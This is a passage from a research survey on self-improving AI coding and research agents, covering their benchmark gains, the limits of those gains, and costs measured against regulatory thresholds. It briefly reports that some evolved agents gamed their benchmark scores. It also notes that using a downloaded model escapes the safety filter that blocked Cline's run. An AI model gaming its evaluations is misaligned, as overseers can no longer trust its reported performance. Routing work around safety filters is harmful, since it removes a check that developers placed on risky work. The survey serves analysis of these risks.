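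Their process starts with a single agent built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting entire files. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The search program picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. High scores raise an agent's chances and existing children lower them, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature that might have prevented its failures.
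3. The parent receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. Any child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

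An agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has no children may therefore be more likely to be chosen as a parent than one that solves 40% and has several. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on each benchmark, and each cycle produced one child. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the code changes and ran the agents on the SWE-bench tests, while OpenAI's o3-mini ran them on the Polyglot tests.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

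On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. That was about as good as the best hand-built open-source agent that the benchmark's organizers had checked. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller, as one would expect when a search picks the best of many noisy scores.

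Most of the changes would seem sensible to any programmer. The agent learned to view selected lines instead of whole files and to replace specific text instead of overwriting everything. It also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and use a model to pick the best one.

Progress was uneven. Two ancestors of the best agent, from cycles 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Version 24 became the starting point for a burst of later improvements.

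Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with each of two parts removed. In one variant, the original agent wrote every change, so the improved agents never wrote any themselves. This variant improved early, but its gains soon tapered off. The other variant had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. Both variants finished with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks.

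The improvements carried over to other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the evolved scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. They carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost matching the agent evolved on Polyglot, which scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, also reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some agents gamed their scores.

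The model's weights never changed, because Zhang and colleagues considered retraining too demanding and left it to future work. The agents also could not change the search procedure, which includes the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. For example, an agent could give itself a better editing tool, but it could not make the search test fewer children more carefully.

### Choosing which version to build on

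*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system developed at about the same time that follows a simpler rule, in which the best version so far always writes the next one. The benchmark score counts for half of a version's rating, and low cost and speed count for a quarter each.

Over 15 rounds, also mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a high of 53% after round 14. The rise was uneven. The score was 38% after round 4, 27% after round 8, 47% after round 9 and 27% after round 13. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent soon wrote itself a tool for editing parts of files, and it later added one for finding where a piece of code is defined. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles where such tools matter less, its score rose only from 65% to 71%.

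Both systems assume that an agent with a good score will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. On SWE-bench and Polyglot, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 0.44 and 0.27 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. Some agents may have scored well by luck, and others through a change that left little room for further improvement.

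The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family instead:

family score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants ÷ tasks they attempted

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its two children pass 8 and 7. Agent B passes only 9, but its children pass 13 and 14. Counting each parent with its children, A's family score is 27 of 60 (45%) and B's is 36 of 60 (60%), so the search will usually build on B. The search also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing.

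Wang and colleagues compared all three systems from the same starting agent, using GPT-5 to write the changes and GPT-5 mini to attempt the SWE-bench tasks. The starting agent scored 40.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised this to 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent to 50.0%. These scores are 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved out of 60, so the order could easily be due to chance. The Self-Improving Coding Agent also ran into repeated errors before it had used half its tests. The order was the same on Polyglot, where scores rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%.

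A longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-built agent. Its lead over SWE-agent was a single task, which is too small to show that the search produced a better agent than human designers had, though it supports the claim that the search matched them.

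### Learning more from each failure

In these systems, an agent plans each change after studying a single failed attempt, so it is hard to tell a weakness in the agent from a peculiarity of the task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets the agent compare attempts that the search has already recorded. The agent can look for a recurring mistake across its own attempts at several tasks. It can also compare its failure with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the family tree.

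A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why this could help. Suppose a task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An agent that sees only that failure and picks a part at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only four of those parts, the agent can choose from those four, and its chance rises to 25%.

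Liu and colleagues ran the Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, and gave both systems the same number of tests and rewrites. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%. The gap was wider on Polyglot, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%.

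The advantage carried over to benchmarks that neither search had used. The scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold lowered it to 13.3%.

Without the comparison between branches, the Mendel Gödel Machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly worse than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it still had a kind of evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacks. Differences of a few points may therefore be luck, especially since Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs. The full system's 15-point lead is harder to attribute to luck.

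### Rewriting an agent that does AI research

An agent that fixes software bugs is still some way from one that does AI research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a research agent at the company Weco AI. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new version outperforms every earlier one on data that the research agent cannot see.

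In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which became the new best version. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs produced only two and four accepted rewrites.

The original research agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full record, which makes its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Srikanth and colleagues replayed another addition, a rule meant to guard against lucky high scores, and found that it had never changed a decision.

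They then tried four of the agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the search. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Version 47 | Version 85 (final) | Built by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code), % | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
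| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The weather result is the most surprising, because the search had included nothing like weather forecasting, but it comes from three attempts at one task. On FML-Bench, the final agent and the one built by Weco's staff perform almost equally well.

Despite the paper's title, the agent that did the rewriting in this run never changed. It was the one Weco's staff had built, and it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run shows that an AI agent can repeatedly improve a research agent, but the improved agents did not help produce the next improvement.

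### Improving without test scores

All these systems decide what to keep by running new agents on benchmark tasks. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026) describes a system, ELITE, that skips this step. An agent reads its own code, proposes seven changes and builds each one separately. Automatic checks discard any version that doesn't run properly. The agent then reads the remaining programs, picks out parts that work well together, and writes one new agent that combines them. For example, it combined a version that showed the agent whether a command had failed with another that could read very long outputs.

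With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ELITE raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%. Ren and colleagues also ran two of the older systems from the same starting agent, and tested all the resulting agents on benchmarks that had not guided any of the searches.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
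| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The older systems gained more than 26 points on the benchmark that guided them and almost nothing elsewhere, which looks like overfitting. A variant of ELITE that kept whichever of the seven versions scored best also showed signs of it, reaching 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but falling to 62.0% on Polyglot. But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because ELITE itself also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, and it never saw a score from any benchmark. The starting agent may have had faults that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro tasks.

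ELITE fits the rule that a loop needs reliable verification, because a system needs little testing when most of its proposals are good. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven versions were much better than their parent, and the other scored 3.3%. The automatic checks still matter, since without them the average score on SWE-bench Pro ended at 59.4%, slightly below where it started.

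### Where the gains level off

Ren and colleagues traced one ELITE run from beginning to end. The first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%. The next four added only 5 points in total, and two of them made the agent worse. Six of the seven candidates in that first successful round scored 77% to 83% on their own, so almost any sensible change would have repaired the starting agent.

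A better starting scaffold led to a slower and smaller improvement. Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from mini-swe-agent, an established human-built agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth and last.

AIDE² levelled off too. By version 47 it had made about 70% of its eventual gain on ALE-Bench and nearly all of its gain on FML-Bench, and no later version did better on the other two benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues later ran six more searches of 50 steps each, starting from version 47. Those searches ended with average grades of about 0.78, almost the same as the original run's final grade.

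Scores stop rising for different reasons. Sometimes the benchmark leaves little room for improvement. An agent that solves 93% of Polyglot cannot gain more than 7 points, however much it improves. ELITE and the two methods compared with it searched in different ways but all scored between 85% and 89% on the same 60 tasks, which suggests that the tasks or the model limited the scores, rather than any one method.

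Replacing the model can show whether it was limiting an agent's score, and in two cases it was. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold scored 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further rewriting. The scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved on Polyglot went from 93% to 97% when Liu and colleagues replaced the small Qwen model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A scaffold can also make a good model perform worse. Robeyns and colleagues tested their agent on competition mathematics and hard science questions, for which it relied on o3-mini. The model alone scored 87% in mathematics and 79% in science, but the agent averaged only 76% at the start and improved little afterwards. They suspect that the steps the agent added to encourage careful reasoning interrupted a model that could already reason well without them.

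The search method matters as well. Zhang and colleagues tested two reduced variants of their system with the same model and tasks, and both stalled earlier than the full version. But if a scaffold has a limited number of faults to fix, a better search can only delay the point where progress stops. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model assumes such a limit, with one perfect scaffold and no further progress once the agent reaches it. None of these runs was long enough to show whether real scaffolds are like that. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know whether their system would have kept improving after 80 cycles.

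### Better at the test or better at improving

Zhang and colleagues reason that rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The best evidence for this is that their variant with a frozen editor did worse than the run with improving editors.

However, the frozen editor was a very basic agent that could only overwrite whole files. Much of the difference may have come from giving the editor a proper editing tool. An agent can make that improvement only once, although it helps with every later change. The experiment doesn't show that the tenth generation of editors was better than the fifth.

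The weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found also count against the assumption, but less than they may seem to. Each parent's own score is noisy, and the best score among an agent's descendants depends partly on how many descendants it had, so even a perfect link between programming skill and self-improvement would look weaker in these data. Family scores predicted the best descendant's score better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but some resemblance is expected because an agent's relatives share most of its code.

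Srikanth and colleagues tested whether a better research agent is also better at improving research agents, in what they call an ignition test. They put version 47 of their agent in charge of rewriting and compared it with the agent built by Weco's staff. Each led three of the six later searches. The searches led by version 47 reached an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the staff's agent reached 0.782. Version 47's searches neared their final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the staff's agent. This might mean that version 47 was faster, but three runs each are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Version 47 was clearly better than the staff's agent on two of the four outside benchmarks, but it showed no visible advantage at improving a research agent.

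No published run shows the steadily larger gains from later rewrites that one would expect if the gain ratio had risen above one. But most of the scores that would show such a trend are too noisy, or too close to 100%, to rule it out.

Even the gains on ordinary tasks may come from repeated attempts rather than rewriting. A search runs an agent on the same tasks many times, and an agent that gets many attempts will solve more of them even if its code never changes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared automatic scaffold rewriting with simple methods that spend more computing time per task, using comparable budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rewriting did no better, and the new scaffolds generalized poorly to other tasks. But on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, scaffolds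 evolved for the particular task did 80% better than a simple search with the same budget. Rewriting seems to help most when the agent lacks a suitable way of working, and repeated attempts can't supply one.

### What newer models achieve without a loop

A group that wants a better agent can run a self-improvement loop or wait for a better model. The table compares the gains from each on SWE-bench Verified. "Failures removed" is the gain divided by the share of tasks that the starting agent failed, which makes it easier to compare systems with different starting scores.

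| System | Base model | Start | End | Failures removed | Did this benchmark guide the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 53% | 43% | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% | Yes |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% | Yes |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% | Yes |
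| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.0% | 73.3% | 26% | No |
| ELITE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.0% | 78.0% | 27% | No |

The four newer models started above 50%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score. The fairest comparison is with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because Ren and colleagues put it in the Darwin Gödel Machine's own starting scaffold. It solved 64.0% of its tasks before any rewriting, compared with 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 80 cycles. On Polyglot, the small Qwen model started at 50.8%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% with o3-mini.

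These figures come from different selections of tasks, so small differences mean little. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started at 64.0% in Ren and colleagues' experiment but at 50.0% in Liu and colleagues'. The gains have shrunk from 30 or more percentage points to between 8 and 10, partly because there is less left to gain. The decline is smaller and less regular when measured by failures removed. Agents that change themselves in other ways have made similar gains. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a table of published results in which Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools while it works on a task, rises from 70.6% to 75.4%.

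A newer model doesn't always make up for a poor scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting scaffold, no better than its predecessor, but 59.5% in the evolved scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from 45.0% to 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold that the Mendel Gödel Machine had evolved for the much smaller Qwen model.

AIDE² let a weaker model outscore a stronger one. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash with the final version scored 1858, while Claude Fable 5 with the starting version scored 1796 on the same budget. Part of that advantage came from fixing a simple fault that had ended 48 of the starting agent's runs early, when their prompts grew too long for the model. On MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 was the strongest model tested, the final version made no measurable difference to Fable 5's score.

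A small group can put an evolved scaffold around each better model it downloads. But most of the rise from 20% to nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified came from better models trained by AI companies, and a group that only rewrites scaffolds has to wait for those companies' next release.

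## What the published experiments cost

Rewriting a scaffold is cheap by the standards of AI companies. Published runs have cost between about $680 and $22,000 and have taken between 17 hours and two weeks. These figures cover only running the loop; someone else had already paid to train the models.

### Five runs and their bills

The Darwin Gödel Machine was the most expensive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000. Robeyns and colleagues paid model providers about $7,000 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their results with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, including reruns of the two older systems, but do not say exactly which experiments that sum covers. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reports the cheapest run in *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*.

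None of the figures includes staff pay or the training of the base model, so the last column lists only other omissions.

| System | Money | Time and hardware | What else the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | $22,000 for one SWE-bench run | Two weeks, with two new agents at a time | Preliminary runs, and two comparison runs at about $10,000 each |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | $7,000 for 15 rounds | About an hour per rewrite, plus testing | The computers that ran the tests |
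| Huxley-Gödel Machine | $5,000 for three methods | 517 processor-hours for 800 tests on SWE-bench | Unclear |
| AIDE² | A fixed budget per task, with no total in the main text | Eight days for 99 rewrites | Nearly everything except the time |
| Cline's run with Kimi K3 | $680 | 17 hours on a rented machine, one billion tokens | Earlier work on Cline's scaffold |

The processor-hours measure time on ordinary computers that run the agents' code and tests, while the language model runs on its provider's chips. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 1,231 processor-hours for the same number of tests. At an assumed five cents per hour, 517 hours cost about $26, so almost all the money in such a run is spent on the language model.

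Staff can easily cost more than the run. At $200,000 per person per year, one engineer supervising the Darwin Gödel Machine for two weeks adds about $7,700, and five researchers building the system for half a year add $500,000. Zhang and colleagues published their code, so a group that copies the system avoids most of the development cost.

### The Kimi K3 run

In Cline's run, an agent raised the open-weight model Kimi K3's score from 69 to 79 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The whole campaign cost about $680, or $68 for each additional task solved. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* reports the better-known figure of about $50, but by Cline's account that amount ($49.80) paid only for the last full test.

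Nor did Kimi K3 improve itself. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol led the editing, and Kimi K3 only attempted the tasks. Sol found faults in Cline's scaffold that had little to do with either model's ability:

- The scaffold gave up when Kimi K3's provider was too busy to answer, which cost it five tasks.
- It stopped agents that were waiting for slow jobs to finish, which cost it two.
- A bug ended one session before it had called the model at all.
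- In two tasks, the agent shut down its own scaffold by accident.

In small trials, the repairs turned all ten failures into passes. Full tests then gave scores of 77 and 79. Cline reports that some of the remaining failures came from limits of the model itself.

The agent saved a lot of labor. In January 2026, four people at Cline took a couple of weeks to raise another model's score from 47% to 57%. This time one engineer wrote a prompt with GPT-5.6's help and checked on the agent every couple of hours.

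Cline also tried to use Claude Fable 5 as the leader, but gave up because a safety filter kept switching the work to an older model. A group that can do the editing with a downloaded model would not face such a filter.

The run used very little compute. If the models used 100 billion parameters per token, a billion tokens took at most about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 1/500,000 of the threshold in California's SB 53. That threshold also counts only training compute.

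### Where the money goes

Most of the money went to testing. Zhang and colleagues spent about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, or $5.83 per task. About 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and so qualified for all 60 tasks. Testing them cost roughly 41 × $350 = $14,350, or 65% of the total, not counting the short tests of failed agents and the longer tests of the best ones.

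The two comparison runs probably cost less because fewer of their agents worked. Only about 26 of 80 qualified in each run, and at $350 per agent that comes to $9,100, close to the reported $10,000.

The choice of test affects the cost as much as the number of agents does. Running sixty Polyglot tasks with the cheaper model o3-mini cost $5, a seventieth of the price on SWE-bench. Testing a candidate in AIDE² also costs far more than proposing one, so Srikanth and colleagues ran the agents being tested on the cheaper of their two models.

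The most detailed accounts of such spending come from Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*. They define the tax as all the tokens that an agent spends on improving itself, including failed attempts, and compare it with the tokens spent on ordinary work:

tax rate = tokens spent on self-improvement ÷ tokens spent on tasks

At a rate of 200%, two of every three tokens go to self-improvement.

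They tested six methods in four settings, combining two models with two series of tasks. One series had 105 software tasks in seven projects, and the other was Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave the agents the tasks in a fixed order and scored each attempt before the agent could learn from it. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

| Method | What it changes | Tasks solved | Tokens on tasks | Tokens on self-improvement | Tax rate |
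|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 69.7% | 186 million | 0 | 0% |
| ReasoningBank | Stored lessons | 69.7% | 190 million | 9 million | 5% |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 71.9% | 182 million | 716 million | 393% |
| RRSI | Scaffold code | 74.2% | 187 million | 418 million | 223% |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | 77.5% | 184 million | 578 million | 314% |
| Simple notes | One short note | 78.7% | 214 million | 0.3 million | 0.1% |

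The last method keeps a note of at most 2,048 tokens, about three pages of text. After every four tasks, the model reads parts of its failed attempts and revises the note. The method includes no test of whether the new note is better. Across the four settings, this method solved at least as many tasks as EvoSkill, RRSI and Meta-Harness, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average.

Verification accounts for most of the difference. Summed over the four settings, it made up 74.8% of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. In one round, Meta-Harness used about 600,000 tokens on a test that could not have helped, because the current scaffold already had a perfect score and only a higher-scoring one could replace it. Between 24% and 53% of the three methods' tax went to changes that no later task used.

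Part of this waste comes from the experiment itself. EvoSkill normally tests its skills on a fixed set of tasks, but Zhang, Li and Wang retested the old skills whenever the set of recent tasks changed. These retests used 1.14 billion tokens. Without them, verification would make up about 52% of EvoSkill's tax instead of 78%.

The evidence that simple notes are cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that they are better. On Terminal-Bench, the lead over Meta-Harness in the table is a single task, and each series ran in only one order. The series were also short. In the software series, agents lost everything they had learned after every 15 tasks, so an expensive improvement had little time to recover its cost. But a group that wants the best possible agent can pay for the search once and use the result for years.

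Making verification cheaper is therefore the obvious way to reduce the cost of such loops. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a method, developed with researchers from NVIDIA and Flower Labs, meant to keep agents improving after they have learned all they can from a fixed test. The university suggests that the method could also reduce computing costs.

### The bill with and without the base model

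The Darwin Gödel Machine's run produced 80 new agents for $22,000, or $275 each. A company could pay for 4,500 such runs a year and stay below AB 1's $100 million spending threshold.

The answer changes if the cost of an experiment includes training the base model. The training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not public, so the following calculation assumes it was $50 million. It also assumes that the developer collected $1 billion in fees for the model, so a customer who spent $22,000 accounts for 0.0022% of its use.

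| What the bill includes | Total | Per new agent | Compared with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run alone | $22,000 | $275 | 0.022% |
| The run and a share of training in proportion to use | $23,100 | $289 | 0.023% |
| The run and all of the training | $50 million | $625,000 | 50% |
| The run, the training and the research behind it | $521 million | $6.5 million | 521% |

The last row uses Denain and Wu's estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Its figure is probably too high because it includes the full cost of research that also helped other models. The second row may count some training costs twice, since a provider's fees presumably already cover part of them.

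The first two rows are the relevant ones for deciding who a rule should apply to. The last two rows bear on whether such loops could exist if no large company had trained a model. They also show the cost if a loop has to replace its own base model. Ten rounds that each train a new model from scratch would cost $500 million at the assumed price, and a small group would have to pay for that training itself.

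Most of the runs in this section rented closed models for the editing, but Wang and colleagues used an open-weight model for the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search on Polyglot. The model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters. At four to eight bits per parameter, its weights take up 240 to 480 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight H100 chips. Renting such a server for two weeks costs about $8,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

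### Whether later points cost more

The Self-Improving Coding Agent cost about $467 per round, assuming equal costs per round. Its best SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 47% in the first nine rounds, at $140 per percentage point, and to 53% in the last six, at $467 per point. The final 6-point increase represents only three tasks out of 50, and scores varied by more than that between rounds, so it is at best weak evidence of further improvement.

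A comparison within the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments shows a similar pattern. The variant in which the original agent made every change improved from 20% to 39% for about $10,000, or $526 per point. The full system reached 50% for another $12,000, or about $1,090 for each additional point. However, the cheaper variant was making little progress by the end, so spending more on it might not have achieved the same gain.

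AIDE² gives a cleaner measure because every version had the same budget for its tests. The search accepted five new versions in its first 47 steps (about one every 9 steps) but only two in the remaining 52 (one every 26).

The largest increase in tests per point gained is between the two Huxley-Gödel Machine searches on SWE-bench. The first used 800 tests to gain 16.7 points, or 48 tests per point. The second used 8,000 tests to gain 8.2 points, or nearly 1,000 per point. But the searches were separate, and the second started from a higher score and used all 500 tasks instead of 60, so its gain was harder to achieve and also more reliable.

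A loop can also reduce the cost of its own tests. The cost of Cline's full test of Kimi K3 fell from $79 to $49.80 because the repaired agents wasted fewer tokens. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, whose rating rewarded low cost, went from $1.91 to $1.70 per problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not reward low cost, and its better agents tended to cost more to run. Neither saving is large enough to offset a doubling or tripling of the cost of each point.

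### What a dangerous loop might cost

The published runs are cheap because a computer can score a programming task in minutes for a few dollars at most. A loop that improves something else needs a different kind of test, which has a different cost. The table uses the same numbers as the Darwin Gödel Machine, 80 new agents and 60 tests per agent, and varies only the kind of test. For training trials, it assumes the same chip speed as before (35% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and a price of $3 per chip-hour.

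| One test | Price per test | Price of 4,800 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Polyglot task with o3-mini | $0.08 | $400 |
| SWE-bench task with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5.83 | $28,000 |
| Training trial of 10¹⁹ FLOP | $24 | $115,000 |
| Training trial of 10²² FLOP | $24,000 | $115 million |

A single large training trial would cost more than the whole Darwin Gödel Machine run, and 4,800 of them would put a developer over AB 1's spending threshold. Running only one trial per candidate would reduce the total cost to $1.9 million, but would make it harder to tell whether a change was an improvement or just got a good result by chance. If trials a thousand times smaller are informative enough, a startup could afford all 4,800.

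Anthropic's research on supervising stronger models cost only about $22 per agent-hour, and a computer could calculate the score. But the method had trouble with full-size models, which illustrates the risk of relying on small trials.

A search for better ways to break into computers may cost about as much as the cheaper experiments in the table, since a program can check whether an attack on a practice network succeeded. The published costs are therefore better evidence about misuse than about a decisive lead, which would probably require improving the base model. For misuse, they show that many groups can afford the search, but not that it would succeed.

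At least one company trying to build self-improving AI expects to need far more than $22,000. Amazon's *Recursive Signs 410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* announces that the company, Recursive, will use Amazon's cloud to run many improvement loops in parallel. The $410 million would pay for more than 18,000 runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, though Recursive may be planning to buy more than a dangerous loop needs. Spread over four years, the total is slightly more than $100 million a year. Over five years it is $82 million a year, and a developer with no other large research costs would avoid AB 1's heaviest duties.

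## Whether small teams can improve the model itself

Most of the cheap runs so far have improved the scaffold, which gets more out of a fixed base model. Those gains have tended to run out, so a lasting self-improvement loop probably has to change the model's weights or the training method. A small team can train an open-weight model further or search for a training method that would make any model better. Further training is affordable, but finding a better method has been hard even for the strongest models researchers have tested.

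### How an agent improves training

An agent that works on training repeats a short routine:

1. It reads the training code and the results of earlier experiments, then proposes a change, such as larger adjustments to the weights early in the run.
2. It edits the code and trains a small model for a few minutes or hours.
3. It measures the result, often as the new model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen.
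4. It keeps the change if the error fell, and otherwise restores the old code.

Small improvements are hard to measure because two runs of the same code end with slightly different errors when they start from different random numbers. Suppose a run's error typically differs from its average by 0.002, and a change lowers that average by 0.001. An agent that compares one run of each version will pick the worse version about 36% of the time. With eight runs of each, it will do so 16% of the time, but the test will take eight times as much compute.

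### Autoresearch on a single chip

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a version of this routine for one chip. His announcement, which appears on Garry's List, describes about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. A person edits the agent's written instructions, and the agent edits the training code. Each training run lasts five minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that an analyst named the pattern "the Karpathy Loop". The loop has one file the agent may change, one score it can test objectively, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

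Karpathy let the agent run for two days. According to Verdent, which cites the news site VentureBeat, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. That is a saving of 11%, or about 0.6% per improvement. But 700 five-minute runs take only about 58 chip-hours, which would cost about $175 at $3 per chip-hour, not counting fees for the model that powers the agent.

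Fortune also mentions critics who thought Karpathy had done little more than rediscover earlier work. Software that tunes training automatically is much older than his agent, but it mostly chose from options people had listed in advance, while his agent can rewrite any line of the file.

The loop isn't recursive. The small model that trains faster is far too weak to do research, and the large model that does the research stays the same. To close the loop, someone would have to use the improvements to train a model that can act as the next researcher. (Whether improvements found on small models hold on large ones is a separate question.)

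Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a longer, stricter search of the same kind. The company gave 18 leading models a recipe for training a 124-million-parameter model to a set level of error in 3,290 steps, and asked them to reach that level in fewer. The best human recipe takes 2,600 steps. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The table shows each model's best result, with costs at $3 per chip-hour.

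| Model | Steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 | $5,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 | $1,700 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 | $2,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 | $3,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,110 | 26% | 1.9 | $1,100 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 | $900 |

Since Kimi K3 is open-weight, a small team could get about halfway to the human record without any developer's permission. Small differences in the table mean little, because results varied a lot between runs, and Prime Intellect usually ran each model at least three times and continued the most promising run.

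None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost all the models came up with the same useful ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. The best models repeated borderline experiments and removed earlier changes that had stopped helping. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single bad run, or mistook a bug in their own code for a flaw in the idea.

### Frontis-MA1

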